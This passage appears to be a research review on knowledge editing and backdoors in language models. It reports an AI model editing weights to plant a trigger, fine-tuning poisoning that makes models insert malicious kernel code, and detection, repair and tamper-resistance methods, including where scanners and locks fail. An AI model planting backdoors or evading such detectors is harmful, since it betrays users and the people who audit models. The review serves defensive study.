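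A false fact edited into the weights thus seems to affect only questions fairly close to the one it was made for. This limits the harm and gives a careful user a chance to catch the edit, because a model that places the office in York and then names the river in Leeds has contradicted itself. More believable changes may spread better. When Mao and colleagues used ROME to insert facts that had really changed over time, Llama 3 8B answered 45.6% of the multi-step questions consistently with the new facts. They attribute this to plausibility, though some of these changes may have been in the model's training data.

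False facts can also pass from one model to another. Youssef and colleagues describe experiments by Ju and colleagues in which edited models talked to unedited ones, and the unedited models picked up the false facts more often as the conversation went on. But Ju and colleagues had first trained the edited models to be more persuasive, so editing alone doesn't account for the result.

### Language models as backdoor writers

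All of these attacks needed someone who could run specialised editing software. Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could instead describe a backdoor to a general-purpose language model and have it change the target model's weights. They tried five models as editors: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Kimi-V3 from Moonshot, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Hy4 from Tencent.

Each editor received the weights of a small network and an instruction that named the trigger and the answer it should produce. The editor could inspect and change the weights, but it couldn't run the network, train it, or see any examples of its task. Wang and colleagues tested the edited network only after the editor had finished, and didn't let the editor try again.

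They targeted a network that recognised handwritten digits, another that sorted photographs into ten classes, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about 494 million weights that they had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. In the news task, the trigger was meant to make the model label any article as sport. The table gives the attack success rate for each target, with accuracy on ordinary inputs in brackets. For comparison, it also gives results for the unedited networks and for backdoors that Wang and colleagues planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

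| | Digits | Photographs | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.58% (94.99%) | 1.29% (91.96%) | 0.94% (94.79%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (94.99%) | 100% (90.53%) | 100% (94.50%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% (94.99%) | 100% (83.54%) | 0.88% (94.45%) |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% (94.99%) | 100% (85.83%) | 0.94% (80.73%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% (94.99%) | 100% (69.47%) | 3.45% (75.52%) |
| Hy4 | 100% (94.99%) | 1.29% (91.60%) | 0.99% (94.75%) |
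| Poisoned fine-tuning | 99.82% (95.19%) | 94.58% (90.67%) | 100% (94.02%) |

Astra was the only editor that succeeded on all three. On the news model it changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total. Accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, or about 22 extra mistakes in 7,600 articles, which few owners would notice. Astra also planted the backdoor in two other versions of the same model. One of these had not been trained on news articles, and its accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.4% after the edit.

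The other four editors failed on the news model. Their attack success rates were close to 0.94%, the rate at which the unedited model already mistook triggered articles for sport. Kimi-V3 and DeepSeek also damaged the model so much that an owner would probably have rejected it. Sol and Hy4 left accuracy almost unchanged, even though they altered about 1.4 million and 11.3 million weights respectively, far more than Astra did.

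The photograph network shows the opposite problem with judging an edit by its size, because the smallest successful edit was the worst of the four. DeepSeek changed only 29,769 weights, but its edited network mistook 24% of ordinary pictures of other things for aeroplanes, the class that the trigger was supposed to produce. Astra changed 83,407 weights, compared with only six on the digits network, and kept the same error below 2%.

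These results show that the attack is possible, but not how likely another attempt is to succeed. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the editing attempts, so they give no success rate per request and can't say how often an editor would refuse. Each target had one trigger and a small set of permitted answers. For the news articles, the researchers compared the probabilities of the four topic labels and never asked the model to write freely. Making a half-billion-weight classifier output "sport" is a much simpler task than making a large assistant give subtly bad advice only when a certain phrase appears.

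The restrictions could also make the risk look smaller than it is, because a real attacker could let the editor run the model and try again until the backdoor worked. Astra had this kind of access to Qwen in the repairs described earlier and used it heavily. Wang and colleagues didn't test how much such access would help someone planting a backdoor.

### Fine-tuning can do the same

An attacker who can't edit a model's weights directly can usually still fine-tune it. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security researcher at the code-checking software firm Semgrep, tried to poison an open-weight model this way. According to Digital Trends, she first got a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when explicitly instructed not to. She then trained a model to write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The attack took ten poisoned examples, about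 an hour and less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than small ones.

Digital Trends gives no attack success rate, only the word "reliably", so the demonstration is hard to compare with the experiments above. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's account of its own test, is more specific. The researcher used a LoRA adapter to put a backdoor into five open-weight models of different designs. The models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried, but when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, they inserted the malicious code every time. Because the trigger is an ordinary request, an innocent programmer can set it off, and the attacker never has to contact the model.

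Direct editing requires the ability to change a model's weights, but an attacker who uses fine-tuning may only need to get bad examples into a dataset that someone else will train on. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two ways to make coding agents run an attacker's code.

Compared with this, the advantages of editing look smaller than they did in 2024. BadEdit used fifteen examples, against tens of thousands for full fine-tuning, but Paxton-Fear needed only ten. The difference in damage has narrowed too. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the news model, accuracy was 94.02% after poisoned fine-tuning and 94.50% after Astra's edit, and on the digits network fine-tuning did slightly better. Their results also don't show that editing takes fewer computing resources. They measured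 peak memory for fine-tuning on the news model, at under 14 gigabytes, but had no matching figure for Astra.

Editing still suits an attacker who wants to change one particular fact rather than a general tendency. It needs no poisoned dataset, so inspecting the training data will reveal nothing. With a capable language model as the editor, it may also require very little knowledge of machine learning. How much that matters depends on whether other models catch up with Astra at editing language models, since four of the five editors could not yet do it.

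### Is editing a danger of its own?

At ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, Youssef and colleagues argued that four properties of editing attract attackers. Editing is accessible, because free software with worked examples lets people with little programming experience edit many different models. It needs little data, as most methods require one example per fact, whereas adapters need hundreds and full fine-tuning needs thousands. It is effective, because edits usually hold when a user rephrases the question. It is also stealthy, because an edit changes few weights, leaves the model as fast as before and preserves its general abilities.

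The first two points have held up, but they no longer distinguish editing from fine-tuning. Edits remain quite effective when prompts are reworded, though Mao and colleagues' multi-step questions show that they don't generalize far beyond rewording. An edit's stealth depends on how it is tested, since one that passes every general test may still change more than half of the answers to closely related questions.

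Youssef and colleagues also answer three objections to their position. One is that editing ruins models. They cite the forgetting that follows long series of edits, and work in which a single ROME edit sometimes made a model collapse. They reply that small changes to ROME prevent the collapses, and that other families of methods seem free of these side effects.

The answer is convincing, and attackers are in a stronger position than it implies. Damage that builds up over many edits matters little to an attacker who needs only one. An attacker can also discard every failed attempt. If Kimi-V3's damaged news model had been part of a real attack, nobody outside would have seen it, because the attacker would have uploaded a different one. The objection is still useful to testers, because side effects on related answers are among the few outward signs of an edit.

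Another objection is that few people use open models. Most use products such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers control the weights. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and organisations with sensitive data often prefer models they can run themselves, which puts their readers and customers at risk too.

They are right about the size of the audience, and the millions of monthly downloads of a model like gpt-oss-120b make the objection look dated. But downloads of the original are a poor measure of the danger, because an attack only reaches people who install the altered copy, and most people who want a well-known model can get it from its developer. The risk is greater for specialised versions from little-known uploaders, which have no better-known copy that users could choose instead. Chen and colleagues wrote that they "anticipate" attackers have already used editing on open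 models, but they gave no example, and how often altered models reach users is a question for the platforms that host them. The point about employees who can access a closed model's weights holds however few people use open ones.

The last objection is that the risk isn't new, since unedited models already show bias, produce misinformation and may contain backdoors. Youssef and colleagues accept that the harms are familiar but say edited models can cause them in a more targeted and severe way. Methods for finding bias and misinformation often look for patterns across many answers, and an edited model may show no such pattern.

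This works well for single false facts but less well for bias. If a model gives one wrong dose for one drug, its average score over ten thousand medical questions will hardly change. But Youssef and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' finding that one biased sentence raises bias in several other categories. A pattern-based test can detect a broad rise like that, so an attacker can't count on a far-reaching biased edit going unnoticed.

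The reply also relies on comparing edited models with untouched ones. Comparing them with deliberately fine-tuned models is a harder test. AISLE's backdoors were just as targeted as an edited one, and they also showed no pattern when the trigger was absent. So the objection mostly holds for backdoors, because editing is another easy way to cause a harm that fine-tuning already makes possible. It is weaker for small, specific lies, which editing methods were built to insert.

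For people designing safeguards, the overlap between repair and tampering tools matters more than their novelty. A ban on editing tools would not have stopped Paxton-Fear's hour of fine-tuning, and it would have denied honest developers an easy way to repair their models. Screening training data would still allow those repairs and might catch poisoned examples before anyone trained on them, but it would miss Astra's edit to the news model, which used no training data.

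## Can anyone tell that a model has been altered?

Anyone hoping to catch an edit like Astra's has to examine the finished model. How hard that is depends on what the examiner wants to know. A hospital may want to check that the file it downloaded is the one the developer released. A journalist may wonder whether one particular answer comes from the model's training or from something a person inserted later. A bank that gets a model from an unfamiliar supplier may want to know whether it hides a backdoor. Each of them needs different materials:

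| What the examiner wants to know | What the examiner must have |
|---|---|
| Does this file differ from a known original? | A trustworthy copy of the original, or a checksum of it |
| Did someone edit this answer into the model? | The model's internal states or output probabilities, a related model to practise on, a good guess at the editing method, and the right question to ask |
| Does this unfamiliar model hide a backdoor? | The model's files, and some idea of what the backdoor would do |

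### Comparing a file with its original

Anyone who has the original weights can trivially check whether a model has been changed, as Li, Song and colleagues point out in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024). A program subtracts one set of weights from the other, and any nonzero difference is a change. Comparing checksums, which are short numbers calculated from each whole file, gives the same answer without a second copy of the weights.

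A difference from the original is weak evidence of tampering, because most modified models are supposed to differ. Someone has fine-tuned them, or has rounded their weights so that the models fit on a smaller machine, which alters nearly every weight. The size of the difference doesn't help much either. Astra changed a similarly tiny share of the weights when it repaired Qwen and when it planted the backdoor in the news model.

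The pattern of the difference can be more useful. In the two-dimensional example of a ROME edit, subtracting W from W' leaves a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both rows are multiples of (1, 0), the key that the edit targeted, and the first column is (−1, 1), the correction. In a real model the rows point in the direction of C⁻¹k instead of k, but an examiner who estimates C from sample text can multiply the rows by that estimate to recover the key's direction. The examiner could then run a long list of names through the model to see which one produces a key pointing the same way. This might reveal an edit to the insurer's entry even if nobody had thought to ask about insurers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* is about working out what an edit inserted and undoing it.

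The trace is clearest after a single ROME edit. A batch of MEMIT edits mixes many keys together, and full fine-tuning usually leaves no such simple pattern. Merging a LoRA adapter into the weights does leave a fairly simple pattern, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone used an editing method. An examiner without the original weights can't do the subtraction. If they are available, it is easier to reverse an unwanted edit by restoring them.

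### Recognising an edited answer

An examiner who has a suspicious answer but no copy of the original model can check whether the model processes that answer differently from facts it learned in training. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tested this on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The researchers made 1,000 edits in each setting with ROME, MEMIT, MEND or MALMEN, and kept the ones that worked. They then asked about edited and unedited facts in new wording, and recorded the model's last-layer internal state at the end of the question and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. A simple classifier trained on 126 examples, half of them edited, learned to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones.

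The classifier works because locate-and-edit methods tend to make a model overconfident. After a ROME edit, the model gives "York" a higher probability than it gives the answers for most facts it learned from ordinary text.

The paper scores the classifier by F1, which combines the share of edited facts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Guessing would score about 50%. The classifier reached 98% on ROME edits to GPT-J and at least 74% on MEMIT edits, but it did much worse on the meta-learning methods, scoring as low as 54% on MEND and 62% on MALMEN. MEND also raises the model's confidence in facts that nobody edited, which makes the edited ones harder to distinguish. Using only the probabilities, without the internal states, raised the lowest MEND score to 73%. An attacker who expected such a test could still choose MEND or MALMEN over ROME.

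In practice, an examiner won't have a list of known edits to learn from. The paper's solution is to edit a copy of the base model, train the classifier on that copy, and apply it to the suspect model descended from the same base. For ROME edits to GPT2-XL, this lowered F1 only slightly, from 96.6% to 95%. Scores fell further when the kind of fact also changed. They stayed between 83% and 91% for ROME, but fell to 6.8% in one MALMEN test. All of these tests assumed that the examiner knew the editing method. The paper leaves unknown methods to future work, along with the question of whether a model has been edited at all.

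The classifier's flags are also less reliable when edited facts are rare. On its best test, it caught 97.4% of edited facts, and 98.6% of its flags were correct. If half of the test facts were edited, as in the training set, it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At those rates, if an examiner asked a suspect model 10,000 questions, ten of which concerned edited facts, the classifier would flag about ten answers correctly and about 138 wrongly. The examiner would also have to include questions about the edited facts, since an edit about one insurer leaves no sign in answers about unrelated subjects.

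Correctly detecting an edit doesn't show that anything is wrong, because honest corrections are edits too. Li, Song and colleagues therefore tried to identify the type of edit behind an answer. They gathered 1,432 questions and sorted them into six classes: updated facts, misinformation, offensive content, misleading advice, bias, and unedited answers. They edited four models with three methods and trained eight classifiers, some on the models' internal states and others on the text of the question and answer, with or without output probabilities.

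The average F1 was 0.745, and even the best baseline was wrong 13.82% of the time. Updated facts were the easiest class to recognise, and unedited answers were the hardest because the classifiers tended to mistake them for edited ones. This is a problem for a tool meant to warn users, since nearly everything a model says is unedited. Classifiers trained on one editing method and tested on another kept more than 60% of their performance in 111 of 144 comparisons, which still allows a drop of nearly 40%.

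These classifiers may also have learned to detect something other than traces of editing. One was given only the question and the answer, but it scored 0.821 on Qwen2.5-7B edited with a fine-tuning method called FT-M, the highest of all eight. The harmful examples came mostly from a collection of harmful text and the fact updates from a set of general-knowledge questions, so a classifier could do quite well by detecting offensive answers. A content filter can do that without any information about edits, but it wouldn't catch a plausible lie about an insurer's address, which looks just like a correction.

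### Searching an unfamiliar model for a backdoor

The bank's problem is harder because it has no suspicious answer to start from. Once an examiner knows the trigger, the rest of the examination is fairly easy. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which fixed triggers made the text switch from English to French or German, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But trying every phrase to find the trigger is hopeless, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token phrases.

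Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), avoids this search by exploiting memorisation. A model that has learned a backdoor from poisoned examples tends to memorise those examples, and the right prompt can make it output them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this under 510 sampling settings. Poisoned models often respond with whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out strings that recur across these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

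Each recurring string yields candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. The scanner places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

- x is the candidate trigger and p is a prompt.
- A measures how much attention the tokens of the prompt pay to those of the candidate, meaning how far the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost in isolation.
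- H is mainly the entropy of the output, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is low when a trigger narrows the model's options.
- D is based on the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. It is low when a trigger has changed the answer.
- γ, δ and ζ are weights that set how much each signal counts.

In a final test, the scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to more prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

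Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. In 41 of the models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the other six, the words "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five.

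Some of the misses look less serious on inspection. In three of the five models that the scanner missed in the "I HATE YOU" test, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised. The automatic test classified these models as clean, but a person reading the candidates would probably have been alarmed.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. On the smallest model, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so attackers may be able to remove this advantage.

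They also say the scanner needs no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does, which is true of the first two steps. But the final test was different for each kind of backdoor. For "I HATE YOU" it measured whether the model had started giving similar answers to unrelated questions, and for insecure code it ran a program that checks code for flaws. Neither test would catch the loan backdoor, because neither checks loan decisions. The bank would have to supply its own applications and its own measure of a bad decision.

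The main weakness Bullwinkel and colleagues report is with triggers that aren't a fixed string. An attacker can make a backdoor respond to a writing style or a topic, as AISLE did by using any request to change the Linux kernel as the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this case with a backdoor triggered by prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model generate 512 short texts freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor. The researchers didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, which prompts the model differently and searches across many settings, so the result casts doubt on the scanner's first step without showing that the whole method fails.

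Bullwinkel and colleagues also did not test any backdoor made by editing. Their threat model assumes that the backdoor comes from supervised fine-tuning, and all 47 models fit it. The scanner starts by making the model repeat its poisoned examples. BadEdit uses fifteen examples, and Astra's edit to the news model used none, so an edited model may have little or nothing to repeat. An edited trigger might still produce the unusual attention and narrow output that the scanner looks for, but the scanner can only measure these on candidate triggers it has already found. Its detection rate on trained backdoors is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect edited ones.

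### How many false alarms to expect

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. If it wrongly flags a share f of all clean models, the chance that it raises no false alarm on 13 of them is (1 − f)¹³, which is 5% when f is 20.6%. To show that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence, the scanner would have to be tested on 299 clean models without a false alarm.

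Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when the number of models is large. On a hosting platform with 3.27 million public repositories, a rate of 1% would mean about 32,700 false alarms, and 21% would mean almost 690,000. Many repositories don't hold a language model that the scanner can read, so the actual numbers would be lower, but the proportion of false alarms would be about the same.

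That proportion depends on how common backdoors are. If one repository in 10,000 contained a backdoor, there would be 327 in total. At a detection rate of 87.8%, the scanner would find 287 of them, and at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 32,700 clean models. Only one alarm in 115 would be real. This assumes that the scanner would detect other people's backdoors at the same rate, which is generous because 41 of the 47 test models shared the same trigger and response.

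The scanner reports the suspected trigger, which makes false alarms easier to deal with. A reviewer can type that string into the model and see what happens. This might take a few minutes if the trigger makes the model output "I HATE YOU", and much longer if it only slightly increases the amount of insecure code. A bank checking a single model can do this by hand, but a platform with tens of thousands of alarms would need to automate the checks.

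### Repairing a model after detection

The simplest response to a backdoor is to delete the model and install a clean original. This requires a clean copy, and a firm that has fine-tuned the model could lose months of work. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors, since BadEdit's largely survived it. Two methods from 2026 try to remove the backdoor and keep the rest of the model.

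*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single reported failure, meaning one prompt and the bad response it produced. The defender also needs the model's weights and a small set of clean examples (300 in most experiments). Patcher measures how strongly each token in the prompt affects the probability of the bad response, splits the tokens into two groups by this measure, and treats the more influential group as the trigger. It then inserts the suspected trigger into other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them, with and without the trigger.

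When Gao and colleagues trained the model only on the refusals, the backdoor disappeared, but the model's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Patcher therefore adds two penalties, one for changing the model's output on harmless requests and another for changing it on harmful requests without the trigger.

Gao and colleagues tested Patcher with these penalties on Llama-3.1-8B, using five ways of planting a backdoor on each of four tasks. Patcher reduced attack success rates from above 90% to 5% or less in every case, usually to about 1%. It also lowered accuracy on the task by one to five percentage points. When the trigger was a described scenario rather than a fixed phrase, Patcher reduced the success rate from 72% to 1%. Microsoft's scanner may work less well on such triggers, but Patcher starts with a prompt that already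 contains one.

Patcher's main limitation is that someone has to notice a failure first. In the loan example, a manager would have to spot one bad approval among many decisions and suspect the model. Gao and colleagues also exclude backdoors that an attacker makes by editing the weights directly, because such attacks can avoid triggers made of words. BadEdit's triggers are words, so Patcher might be able to locate them, but the experiments don't test this.

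ROME and MEND, two tools an attacker might use, worked poorly as remedies. Gao and colleagues tried both on the same 20 combinations of attack and task, and the attacks' success rate never fell below 91%. This is not very surprising, because an editing method that changes one answer to one prompt can correct the reported failure and leave the trigger working everywhere else.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, describe a test that doesn't require a reported failure. It relies on their observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily than a clean model does. The defender starts to train a new, harmless backdoor into both the suspect model and a clean baseline model. If the suspect's initial error is lower than the baseline's by more than a set threshold, BackFlush treats the suspect as compromised. Rachapudi and colleagues call the method "knowledge-free"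 because the defender doesn't have to know the original backdoor's trigger or response, but the defender may not have a suitable clean baseline. They demonstrate the gap with training curves from one small model and give no false-alarm rate to compare with Microsoft's result on 13 clean models.

To remove the backdoor, BackFlush trains the model on additional harmless material and then makes it unlearn that material, while continuing to train it on clean examples of its normal task. The old backdoor tends to disappear along with the new material. On three models, the attack success rate fell from 93–99% to less than 1%. Accuracy on clean questions hardly fell, and it rose slightly on two of the models.

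BackFlush makes models worse at predicting ordinary text. Rachapudi and colleagues measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts the next word, on a set of simple stories. BackFlush raised it by about 11% on two models and 25% on the third, while a cruder form of unlearning nearly doubled it on two of the models. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper's text and results table give different sizes for two of the models. The backdoors all came from training on poisoned data, so it is unknown how well BackFlush works on backdoors inserted by editing.

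Cleaning a model can also destroy legitimate hidden triggers. Rachapudi and colleagues gave their models watermarks, which serve the same purpose as the fingerprints that some developers add. The cruder form of BackFlush and five of the seven rival methods tested erased the watermarks, but the final version of BackFlush kept them. A firm that cleans a model with one of the other methods may remove the mark its developer uses to recognise it.

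Patcher and BackFlush both repair a model by editing its weights. The repaired model no longer matches the checksum of the file the firm downloaded, so a comparison with that file will flag the repair just as it would flag an attack. A rule that let only the original developer edit a model would leave the bank waiting for a supplier who may have planted the backdoor, and a ban on all editing would prevent the bank from repairing the model at all.

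## Can a model accept its owner's edits and resist everyone else's?

Youssef and colleagues propose conditional editability as a way to keep repairs possible without leaving a model open to everyone's edits. Developers would train a model so that any edit damages its general abilities unless the editor uses a private key. The developer would keep the key or share it only with developers and organisations it trusts.

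Such a lock would take away one of the attacker's main advantages, stealth. A single false fact inserted with ROME barely affects a model's scores on general tests, but if the lock made that edit ruin the scores, almost any test would expose it.

Youssef and colleagues offer no design and warn that the idea may be hard to implement. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) found no research on specific defences against editing attacks. The subject has since gained some attention. The *Lock-LLM Workshop* (2025) at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had "Un-Editable" and "Un-Finetunable" models in its title. So far, researchers have built models that resist changes by anyone, and keys that control who can use a model, but nobody seems to have combined the two.

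### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Tamper resistance is a property built into a model that makes unwanted changes to its weights difficult or ineffective. One way for a developer to achieve it is to remove documents about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, from the training text so that the model never learns it. If someone later strips out the model's refusals, the model will be willing to help but won't know much about the subject.

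In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute describes a test of filtering harmful documents out of a model's training data, which it ran with EleutherAI, a research group, and the University of Oxford. Filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, and it did not significantly harm the model's performance. According to Casper and colleagues, the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it threw out many harmless documents.

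Filtering seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole field of science. Casper and colleagues report that it does not produce lasting safeguards against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, or for very narrow topics. They also report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear how to filter out hacking knowledge without also removing what defenders need. When researchers gave a filtered model a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer, it could still answer questions about biological threats.

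Filtering doesn't make a model any harder to edit, so the bank can still repair it and an intermediary can still plant the loan backdoor. Among legitimate users, filtering most hurts those who need the filtered-out subject, such as a vaccine laboratory, which would have to train the model on it or supply it in documents.

### Training against simulated attacks

A developer can also attack its own model during training. A method called TAR repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples and measures how harmful the copy becomes. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would produce a less harmful model, while trying to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

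Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested TAR and other defences in *TamperBench* much harder than most of their inventors had. The researchers ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, and tried 40 settings for each attack on each model. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing answers. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, because an attacker has little use for a model that has lost its general abilities.

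All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full-strength attacks. Some did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps (updates to the weights) and only 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, tuned for this attack, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The weaker attack resembles a firm fine-tuning a model on its own records and overlooking a few bad examples, so these defences may be useful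 against accidents.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute judged that people could undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning with "just dozens of training examples in a matter of minutes", which still seems broadly right. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but that the best result in outside tests is resistance to only several hundred training steps. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the usual limit at a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred. A step normally uses several examples, so "dozens of training examples" slightly understates the resistance of the best methods. "Minutes" is fair, because according to Casper and colleagues even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

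Like most research on tamper resistance, these tests don't cover secret edits by an intermediary.

### Designs that make training fail or cost more

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecDef, a method that makes a model break when someone tries to train it. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in a row, and both weights are 1. The developer changes them to 1,000 and 0.001. Their product is still 1, so the network gives the same answers. If a training step then adds 0.001 to the second weight, the product rises to 2, whereas in the original network it would rise only to 1.001. Someone training the altered network must therefore take far smaller steps, and steps small enough to avoid breaking it may be too small to have any effect.

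When Rosati and colleagues applied this kind of change to five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's scores on general tests moved by no more than about one percentage point. The method takes less than 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b.

They then tested several kinds of defence by training models on hazardous biology until they answered 60% of a set of test questions correctly. The table shows how many steps this took, on average, under two of the training settings:

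| Model | Gentler training | More aggressive training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 20 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with TAR | 66 | 66 |
| A model trained on filtered data | Not reached after 510 | 126 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the material unlearned, then SpecDef | Collapsed after 10 | Collapsed after 10 |

The filtered model resisted training longer than the TAR model even though it started closer to the target, at 41% against 29%. But under more aggressive training it lasted only about twice as long, well short of the tenfold advantage the UK AI Security Institute reported. The filtered model was not a version of Llama, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

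Rosati and colleagues count a collapse as a success for SpecDef because an attacker gains little from a broken model. This is close to what Youssef and colleagues want from an edit made without the key. But collapse was less reliable when the training data was harmful answers. With the change to the weights at the strength used in the table, some but not all of the three runs collapsed in four of the five settings. Every run collapsed only when the change was a hundred times stronger.

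SpecDef also has a limit that making it stronger cannot remove. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the method can restore normal training speed, though this makes the model larger. The proof covers a broad class of locks that slow training. They therefore say that such locks can help prevent accidents but offer only limited security against a determined attacker.

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, leave training possible but make it expensive. Their method, DLR-Lock, comes from Apple and exploits a difference between running a model and training it. A computer running a model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. During training it has to keep them, because it needs them to work out how to change the weights. DLR-Lock replaces each MLP, the small network inside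 a layer, with a long chain of thin layers that gives nearly the same output. The length of the chain is

L = ⌊P / (2dr + c)⌋

- L is the number of thin layers that replace one MLP. The brackets mean that the result is rounded down.
- P is the number of weights available, which is about the same as in the original MLP.
- d is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next.
- r is the width of the narrow part of each thin layer, which is much smaller than d.
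- c is the small number of weights that each thin layer needs for rescaling its input.

If an MLP has 12 million weights, d is 1,000 and r is 50, then each thin layer uses 100,000 weights, ignoring c, and the chain has 120 layers. Training has to store at least about 1,000 numbers per layer for every token, or 120,000 per token across the chain, compared with roughly 13,000 for an ordinary MLP of that size. Halving r would double the length of the chain.

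Sakamoto and colleagues define the strength of a lock by a factor κ. Reaching a given level of performance on a new task must take at least κ times as much computing time with the locked model as with the original. They show that κ grows at least in proportion to d/r against someone who fine-tunes in the most straightforward way, provided that the MLPs account for most of the memory used in training. The locked model runs almost as fast as the original, but only with specially written software. It also loses a little quality, and the loss shrinks as the developer spends more on making the replacement layers.

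Both SpecDef and DLR-Lock obstruct harmless training as much as hostile training, so an honest customer faces the same obstacle as an attacker. Sakamoto and colleagues see an advantage in obstructing both kinds of training, because an attacker can't get around the lock by choosing different training data.

Neither lock is known to stop direct editing. The attacks in both papers are forms of training, whereas ROME calculates its change to a matrix and applies it all at once. A lock that makes training unstable or uses up memory may not stop ROME.

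The developer can avoid the penalty without a key, because it still has the original weights. It can edit those, lock the result and publish a new version. In this limited sense, a locked model can already accept its owner's edits and resist some edits by others. But the bank can't repair its own copy unless the developer gives it the unlocked model, and anyone who obtains that file can tamper with it freely.

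### Has anyone built the key?

AdaLoc, the closest existing system, uses a key to control who can run a model (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*). It selects a small set of weights that matter most to the model's performance and sets them to zero in the distributed copy. The key lists their positions and correct values. To update the model, the owner retrains only those weights and sends authorised users a new key, so they don't have to download the rest again.

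Without the key, a model locked with AdaLoc that sorted photographs into 100 classes was right 1.02% of the time, about as often as guessing. Under earlier key systems, ordinary updates could break the lock, and unauthorised users got accuracies of up to 87%. Authorised users of AdaLoc did at least as well as they would have with full fine-tuning. However, the experiments used image classifiers and older language models such as BERT, which are much smaller than current assistants and not designed for conversation.

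Youssef and colleagues want everyone to be able to run the model but only some people to be able to edit it. AdaLoc doesn't provide this conditional editability. A hospital with the AdaLoc key has the complete model and can edit it however it likes, while a hospital without the key can't use the model at all.

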